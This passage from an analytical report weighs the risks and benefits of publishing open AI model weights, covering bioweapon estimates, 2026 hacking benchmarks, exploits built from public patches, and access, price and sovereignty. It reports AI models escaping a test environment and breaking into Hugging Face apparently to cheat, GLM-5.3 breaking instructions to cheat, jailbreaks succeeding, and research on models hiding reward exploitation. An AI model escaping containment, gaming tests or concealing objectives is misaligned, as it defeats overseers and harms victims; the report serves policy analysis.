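All 13 open models that Reflection tested, including Beam, beat the expert reference score on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The novices' near-total failure in the laboratory trial is therefore another sign that test scores overstate what beginners can do with a model. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, who can spot errors and ask better questions. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the trial's organisers calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, and adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate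 real effects.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to quantify the whole decision about whether to release a model's weights in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models that really could help amateurs make biological weapons.

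He estimated about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, with great uncertainty. Most years would bring few or none. The average comes mainly from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the expected damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. In the worked example, *B* would have to be at least $8 billion a month to match that damage.

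Even so, Greenblatt thought that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humanity at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from this and related causes at perhaps 20% of the world's population. Open weights could help prevent such an outcome by letting outside researchers study and alter capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. But he would not campaign for publication, because it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk.

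The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is rough. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected 30,000 a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a chance nearer 0.3% or some much deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt allows for very bad cases, including a wave of imitators after a first attack. The most uncertain figure is the number of competent people who would want to start a pandemic. One reader objected that terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill many people and have rarely used them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability this small.

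The estimate also compares publication with a world in which no model of this kind is public and closed models have good safeguards. That is the right comparison for open release as a whole, and it avoids the two-developer mistake, but it overstates the extra risk from one more release once similar weights are available.

It was also uncertain whether any model had reached the dangerous level. Greenblatt estimated perhaps a 35% chance that o3 had, when skilled users got the most out of it. The laboratory trial, in which novices could use o3, suggests that this estimate is somewhat too high for amateurs, but it does not resolve the question for models released since.

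His favourable conclusion depends far more on the benefit to safety research. The expected toll of a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so publication would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by about one part in 16,000, which almost any real contribution to safety research would do. But publication could just as easily raise the risk of losing control by the same amount, for example by helping more groups build powerful AI, and nobody can measure an effect that small. On these numbers, the answer depends on whether open weights make a takeover slightly less likely or slightly more likely.

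The benefit is uncertain. Another reader said that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with small ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit by publishing small models and keeping the largest closed. Greenblatt replied that larger models might become more useful for this research, but he thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter. He also accepted that the case for open releases would weaken if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

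He also does not extend the argument to every future model. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons would also probably be too dangerous to publish.

His advice on precautions is easier to accept, because it does not depend on the chance of an AI takeover. He wants developers to test for biological risk, filter virology out of the training data and press for better DNA screening. He thinks better screening could remove most of the danger from models that help only amateurs, and he guesses that filtering could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. The filtering estimate may be optimistic for skilled attackers, because researchers have easily restored filtered knowledge in biological models. But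 many of the amateurs he has in mind could not do this themselves and would need somebody to share an altered copy.

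## Whether attackers or defenders gain more: the cybersecurity evidence of 2026

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues saw little added risk from open models that find software flaws, as long as defenders kept better access to such tools than attackers. By 2026 that condition was much harder to meet. In April Anthropic announced a closed model that could build complete attacks on widely used software without human help. By the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that came close to it on some tests.

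### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing dangerous knowledge prevents more misuse than it causes. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have found the knowledge anyway, and none to those who cannot apply it. It most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing model weights widens this zone because attackers no longer have to pay to train a model or, increasingly, understand how an attack works.

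Publishing a flaw helps defenders if it tells them something new, a good remedy exists and they can get it to everyone at risk. Software usually meets these conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and deliver it by automatic update. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

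Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They were thinking mostly of models that imitate people. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which can't be patched like a software flaw.

Publishing a powerful model ought to be easiest to justify in cybersecurity, because people can patch the software it attacks. A single patch can fix a published flaw, but defenders have to keep patching after a model is published, because it can find new flaws for as long as people run it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more then depends on whether defenders can find flaws, repair them and deliver the repairs before attackers find and use the same flaws.

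### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The company worried more about the model's ability to write exploits for flaws than about its ability to find them. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit those it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

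One benchmark tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run code of its own choosing. According to Anthropic, no other model did so with even one in the same set-up.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the programme aims to find and patch flaws before users of next-generation models find them. Anthropic's researchers report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

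A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix, so the number of flaws fixed matters more than the number found. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish it. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws, probably found with AI tools, in three days, and everyone who runs Linux then had to install the fixes.

### How far open models trail in hacking

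Vetted access gives defenders a head start that lasts until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of this head start in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched open models with earlier closed models that performed about equally well.

Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks, such as working out what a finished program does or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In 2025,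 AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. One requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. AISI reports an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, but regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model with the necessary hacking skill may also stall because it fails to keep track of a long task.

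The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which partly makes up for its lower ability if the attacker can tolerate failures. But failed attempts may alert the victim. AISI's simulated networks had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate every model's ability.

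The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. But Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits. Neither agency's result showed how long open models would take to match Mythos Preview, which AISI considered one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

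### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes what happened when Hugging Face tried to investigate.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with the leading closed models. This required showing the models real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because the AI companies could not tell whether they came from an investigator or an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With its help, staff reconstructed the timeline, identified which login details the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this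 took hours instead of days, and none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards meant to stop attackers can obstruct defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence that defenders need public weights for the most capable models. AI companies could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams before an emergency, as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to do, though some victims will still refuse to send their data to an outside company. Reading a log also takes less hacking skill than writing an exploit. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, yet it scored zero when Anthropic later tested its ability to take full control of programs. Defenders may therefore get much of this help from open models that add fairly little to what attackers can do.

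Criminals also value a model that runs privately and rarely refuses requests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes attackers who manage teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in with little effort. Saxe thinks earlier attack tools helped defenders more than attackers, but worries about GLM-5.2 even though it is much less capable than Mythos. In this view, a model that can help with many ordinary criminal tasks could do more damage than one with a rare skill.

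### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a model trained in controlled environments specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI considered the model so capable that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let only selected security partners use the model. Z.AI said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

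*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the two weeks Z.AI published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. One of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find a software flaw often wait about a month before publishing it. Z.AI allowed half as long for a model that can find thousands of flaws. The partners could use the time to test GLM-5.3 and look for urgent problems, but they could not have repaired much of what it found.

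Z.AI compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, and Anthropic compared it with the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic limits both Mythos models to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's figures, and Vonk (2026) reports Anthropic's in *Open weights, no brakes*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws in code | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Z.AI |
| Exploiting V8 flaws, with credit for partial progress | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.AI |
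| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.AI |
| Complete exploits for V8 flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| Full control of open-source programs | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview was six exploits in 410 attempts, which could be due to chance. So Z.AI had nearly caught up with the model that Anthropic withheld in April, but by then Anthropic's vetted customers had a better one.

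CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that it found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September. One of its researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

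Anthropic also tried simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's refusals, and they worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. These rates matter less for someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person can also retrain the model. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, chose the tests itself, and got results that support its own decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Others have found much the same, though. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 carry out multi-stage attacks. The model also broke its instructions in some of Irregular's tests, so its high scores do not always prove skill. The best independent check came a month later, when the research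 group Epoch AI had the model attack a real browser.

### Turning repairs into attacks

Firefox's code is public, so when its developer, Mozilla, fixes a flaw, anyone can read the fix before the new version of the browser reaches users. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap. An attacker who compares the old code with the new can work out the flaw and use it against people who still have the old version. This used to take so much time and skill that few attackers tried.

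*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

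The published corrections were not enough by themselves. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a corrected memory flaw to get partial control, but Firefox's other protections stopped it from reading the file. It then identified the cause of its repeated crashes and added further stages until the attack succeeded. Against the newest versions, it also used a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which corrected it in the 27 October version.

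The experiment cost far more than $1,000 in total. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation, and about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues do not think these failures show that Chrome is safe from a better-designed attempt or a stronger open model. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

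Even so, the result weakens the argument that defenders have the advantage in software because they can patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that defensive knowledge can sometimes be used to build a better attack, and attackers can now easily get such knowledge from a published patch. Defenders can respond by keeping patches private until release and by releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but that is slow when an attack takes 12 hours to build. Keeping code private gives companies some protection, though probably not for long, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover patches from compiled Windows programs.

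Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise, and no AI provider, including Z.AI, refused or blocked it. They therefore did not have to remove the safeguards or run the weights privately. Even after publishing the weights, Z.AI could have monitored and blocked people who used GLM-5.3 through its own service, but it gave up that protection in this case.

### The attacks that followed

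Nathan Lambert, the Interconnects writer who had defended open weights in April, responded to the warnings about GLM-5.3 on 6 October. By then, the weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. The predictions of disaster were testable, and he expected them to prove wrong.

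This was a fair challenge to the strongest predictions. Lambert later quoted some of them, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. But five or six weeks is a short time to look for harm. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims may take months to notice a break-in or never report it. Attacks made with a private copy of GLM-5.3 also aren't marked as such. AI companies can search their records for misuse of the models they host, but not for misuse of private copies, so public reports are likely to miss misuse of open models more often.

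The news got worse within three weeks. On 21 and 22 October, software makers disclosed so many serious flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". One of them, PHP2Shell, let attackers who had not logged in run code on websites that use the programming language PHP. Another, in the programming platform GitLab, had the highest possible severity rating and had existed since 2014, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated news summary. Cimpanu reported in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (2026) that attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell by 23 October.

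A burst of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. It may mean that defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do, in which case some of the disruption is a necessary part of becoming safer. But attackers can also use each disclosure to find the flaw, and the PHP2Shell attacks show how little time defenders then have for fixing it.

Some attackers were using AI by then. Ransomware criminals, who lock up or steal data and demand payment, had AI agents carry out break-ins while people approved the steps. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's summary, Microsoft linked another campaign to a China-aligned group that used ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework, against more than 2,250 organisations with Microsoft 365 accounts. In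 some cases the group had privileged access within three hours. Such a framework directs a model and can usually work with either an open or a closed one. Neither campaign by itself shows that open weights made the difference.

On 30 October Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his view, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He thought the trouble had so far fallen mostly on companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure had kept working. He also pointed out that the Firefox attack is only one step in a crime, since someone still has to bring victims to the web page and profit from the stolen files.

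Lambert expects the rise in newly disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system is working. But responders would be busier whether attacks were rising or defenders were rushing to repair newly disclosed flaws.

Lambert was probably right that GLM-5.3 would not cause an immediate catastrophe. But the evidence to November is consistent with a moderate increase in attacks that investigators cannot yet attribute to any particular model, so it does not support the stronger claim that publishing GLM-5.3 did little harm.

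### Whether the head start was long enough

Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for a little under five months before Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Other measures give a longer lead. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines many tests into one index and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, a level that would predate Mythos Preview. The five-month figure comes from exploit tests alone and is probably the better guide to when attackers got the ability that had worried Anthropic.

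How much a five-month head start helps defenders depends on how fast they repair software. Suppose they learn of a batch of flaws on the first day and repair half of the remaining flaws every *m* months. After a head start of *T* months, the share still unrepaired is 2<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>. If *m* is 3, 31% of the flaws are unrepaired after five months. If *m* is 12, 75% are. In that case, extending the head start to seven months would lower the share only to 67%, while repairing flaws twice as fast would lower it to 56%.

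These repair rates are invented, and real rates vary. A browser maker can update most users within days, while some hospital equipment will never get an update. The head start was therefore probably long enough to protect well-staffed companies that update their products automatically, but too short for many volunteer projects and the organisations that depend on them.

Defenders keep some advantage after an open model catches up. By August the vetted organisations had Mythos 5, which completed nearly twice as many attack-development tasks as GLM-5.3 in six hours, so they could look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. Defenders will keep this lead as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones. The lead helps only if repairs keep pace with discoveries, because someone with a weaker tool could later find and exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed.

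An article in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer and concentrate on securing their systems. Securing systems is sound advice whatever happens to open weights, but it takes time, which is a reason to value delay. A developer with a model like GLM-5.3 could justify a delay of several months more easily than Z.AI's two weeks, provided that defenders could use the model in the meantime and had the staff to fix the vulnerabilities it found.

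A developer might object that a rival would publish a similar model anyway, and Moonshot did follow with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, but this doesn't let a developer make the rival wait.

### What record would settle the question

The most useful record of each serious flaw would give the dates when someone first found it, when most users had the fix, and when the first attack occurred. Attackers would be gaining if, after August 2026, attacks increasingly came before most users had the fix. Defenders would be gaining if fewer attacks came before then, even if the total number of flaws rose, so a count of flaws alone is not enough to tell which side is gaining.

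Investigators would also need to record which model the attackers used and whether they ran it themselves. For privately run models, this evidence will come mostly from seized or carelessly exposed computers. It would also help to know what the attackers could have done without the weights. Epoch AI got the same help from a hosted model with poor safeguards, and a gang that can do so would lose little if the weights were private.

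The record should cover the benefits too. Hugging Face told the public how it used GLM-5.2, but most companies have no reason to announce that an open model helped them find a flaw or stop an intruder. Researchers could survey security teams about how often they used open models, for what, and whether a closed model had refused the same work.

Researchers could soon test whether Glasswing gave defenders a useful head start. They could compare software whose maintainers had access to Mythos Preview with similar software whose maintainers did not, counting successful attacks on each before and after the release of GLM-5.3. If the head start worked, attacks should have risen less on the first group. The groups would have to be similar in other ways, because Anthropic chose partners with important products, and such companies usually have better security teams and face more attackers.

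## What is lost when access is restricted

A developer that withholds a model like GLM-5.3 gives software maintainers more time, but people with harmless uses for the weights have to wait too. Even Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which withheld Mythos, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

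How much is lost depends on how broad the restriction is. If one company delays its newest model by three months, people still have every earlier open model and lose only the improvement. They would lose far more under a general ban on publishing weights, because the models they already have would go out of date.

### Safety research

Researchers can do many safety studies with only a hosted model, such as testing whether it refuses dangerous requests or measuring how much it helps novices in a laboratory.

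Researchers need more than a model's answers to learn why it behaves as it does. A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer. Someone with the weights can record these numbers, change them partway through and see how the answer changes.

Researchers can do substantial work of this kind through a hosted service, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. Some recommended that AI enslave people.

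Researchers using OpenAI's service could not look inside the model to find the cause of its hostile answers. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied such answers in an open-weight Qwen model for *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the model's activations during hostile and ordinary answers and extracted a single pattern that separated the two. This required access to the activations, which an ordinary API does not provide. Removing the pattern while the model ran stopped most of the hostile answers, even in copies fine-tuned on different harmful data. Developers can now look for similar patterns in their own models.

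An Anthropic experiment compared access to a model's weights with access through an API. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only an API failed. The other teams found important clues in the training data, which the API team also lacked, so the weights alone may have mattered less than the result suggests. The successful teams did not need Anthropic to publish the model.

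Remote access could replace much of what researchers get from public weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers send in programs that record or change their activations. Shevlane proposed something similar for closed models. The Fabric's method should work on those too, though developers may worry that such detailed access would help competitors copy a model.

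Researchers' independence is harder to replace, because the developer chooses who takes part and can end a study it dislikes. Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use discouraged independent testing because researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued.

Nuclear secrecy harmed science and public accountability in similar ways. American, British and Soviet scientists worked on fusion power separately and largely in secret until 1958, often repeating one another's work. Secrecy also hid abuses. Doctors working for the US nuclear programme injected 18 patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. Under an official memo from 1947, staff had to classify documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

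Publishing only small models would preserve much safety research, but somebody outside the companies would still need access to large models to check that findings from small models also hold for large ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has about 200 times as many weights as the Qwen model that Soligo and colleagues studied.

### Privacy and reliability

A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers keeps patients' records in-house, and it can go on using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt or stops serving the hospital's country. The model will also keep behaving the same way unless the hospital changes it.

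Users of hosted models depend on the provider for continued access. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers.

A longer interruption came in June 2026, when US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for about three weeks. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that use of Fable 5 through Vercel's service, which passes businesses' requests to many models, returned almost exactly to its earlier level. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Many of the original users had probably switched to something else, although some may only have been trying out a new model.

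Contracts can provide much of the privacy that is lost when access to model weights is restricted. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, but the order did not cover business customers whose contracts already barred OpenAI from storing their data. Google also sells a version of its closed Gemini models that runs on machines in the customer's building, without an internet connection if necessary.

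But a promise to keep no records weakens the monitoring that makes a hosted model safer than a public one. An automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later search several weeks of requests for a suspicious pattern. A developer can reasonably accept that risk for a hospital. A journalist or a three-person company may want the same privacy and have much less chance of getting it.

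Local hosting can also be unreliable, because the user has to keep the servers running. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. About a quarter of respondents named maintenance as an obstacle, and slightly more named the cost of computing. Many organisations would get better service by paying another company to host an open model. They would give up some privacy, but could switch hosts if the first one failed.

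### Price and competition

Open models are usually cheaper. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index of ability, at 30% of the price, and three points below the overall leader, at 60% of the price.

In July, open models on Vercel's service cost about a seventh as much per token as those of the leading closed developers. This difference overstates the saving on any particular job, because customers tended to use the cheapest models for simpler work. Some closed models are cheap too. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the service's average price, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth.

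Use of open models grew quickly during 2026. Their share of the tokens passing through Vercel rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, when they accounted for 8.6% of spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the share reached 56% in August. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a rise from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November at Databricks, which sells data and AI services to large companies. Each company counts only traffic on its own service, and *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise".

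These customers were using hosted models, so a developer could have offered them the same low price without publishing the weights. Public weights matter because they limit what the developer can charge later. In August DeepSeek raised its list price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, but any company with suitable chips could still offer the older versions of its models for less. Databricks counts GLM, DeepSeek and Llama among the open models, and runs them alongside closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It needs an agreement to offer the closed models, but the MIT licence lets anyone host GLM-5.3.

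Some of this competition may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House's committee on China, reported that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses while receiving state funds and subsidised computing. The committees want American companies to build competing open models, so they have a reason to stress this, but prices that depend on subsidies could rise.

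Restricting only the most capable open models would leave plenty of cheap ones for simple work but remove those that compete with the most expensive closed models. According to Vercel, Moonshot's and Z.ai's newest models accounted for the entire increase in spending on open models in July. Competition among closed developers would have to replace the pressure that the restricted models put on prices.

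### Who controls AI

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Democratising AI* (2023) that people use "democratise" for four different aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing the profits more widely, and giving the public a say in how companies develop and use it. Publishing weights helps more people use and build AI. It does not by itself share the profits, and it can work against public control because one company makes a permanent decision for everybody.

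*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) applies this reasoning to models that may be too dangerous to publish. It suggests that developers could spread influence over a model in other ways, for example by involving the public in decisions about it.

Seger's distinction is useful, but the substitutes for open release have so far been weak. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a research model to follow them. The company had no obligation to use those rules in its products. By contrast, a company that publishes weights gives up power it cannot take back, though only people who can run the model gain any.

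Governments that rely on foreign suppliers have particular reason to want that permanence. *Let's make China work for us, securely*, a 2026 opinion article about India, points out that a company under US jurisdiction processes every request an Indian bank sends to Claude or ChatGPT. It argues that a Chinese open model on Indian hardware might leave the bank more independent. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* counts roughly 130 government-backed AI projects outside the US and China, up from about 50 in 2024. Many are meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

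Suppliers have noticed this demand. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US restricted Anthropic's models, advertising that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The article treats both releases as responses to American policy. Since nobody can train and test a model overnight, the policy probably affected the advertising more than the release.

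Free weights can also create a new dependence. Another article in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build Ethiopia's telephone network, after which the country needed years to regain bargaining power. The danger is real if the same supplier also provides the chips, cloud services and technical support. But a government can run a downloaded model on other companies' machines, so it can leave the supplier more easily than Ethiopia could with telephone equipment.

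Hardware also limits this independence. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Many universities and nearly all governments could afford a server, but most individuals could not. Countries also buy many of their AI chips from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls. Open weights therefore spread power mainly to institutions, and they reduce but do not end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

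A few companies, and increasingly their governments, still decide whether new open models appear. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cites reports that Chinese officials had discussed curbing foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In October, after Beijing drafted export controls, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS then wrote *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* CNAS described the controls as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep releasing basic models freely while confining the most sensitive ones to domestic use.

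A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would soon fall further behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If no new open models appeared for a year, the lag would grow to 16.4 months. On the same trend, closed models could then complete tasks about eight times as long as the downloaded models could (2<sup>16.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 7.9). The old models would still be a useful backup for routine work, but they would be a poor substitute for continued access.

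Brookings (2026) considers full national independence in AI impractical and recommends that countries use several suppliers and make it easy to switch between them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to seek guaranteed access to foreign models while keeping domestic or adapted open models in case that access fails. This approach seems sensible, and it makes open weights valuable even to a government that normally uses a closed model. But guaranteed access lasts only as long as the supplier's government allows it. In June, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) listed Washington's ad hoc decisions about who may use advanced models as one obstacle to exporting American AI.

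### Evidence that restricted access is enough

For safety research, the best evidence would come from a larger version of Anthropic's auditing experiment. Every team would get the same training data, but some would have an ordinary API, some remote access to activations, and some the weights. If the teams with remote access to activations found hidden faults as often as those with the weights, there would be much less reason to publish a model for audits. A research programme would also have to record how many qualified applicants it rejected, how long accepted applicants waited, and whether it let them publish results that embarrassed the developer.

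Developers could show that hosted models are reliable by keeping old versions available for several years and publicly reporting every service interruption. To show that hosted models can also protect privacy, they would need to give small customers the same protection as hospitals and banks while still catching serious misuse.

Economists could study the effect of open models on price by comparing closed models that have an open rival of similar ability with closed models that do not. If prices fell equally fast in both groups, competition among closed developers would probably be enough to bring prices down. If closed developers cut prices mainly when an open rival appeared, restriction would cost customers more than one would estimate from current price lists.

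A country's dependence on a foreign supplier is the hardest kind to test, because the test is whether the supplier would keep serving the country during a serious dispute with the supplier's own government. Contracts signed beforehand are weak evidence that it would, since that government can order the company to break them.

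## Whether governments can keep weights from being published

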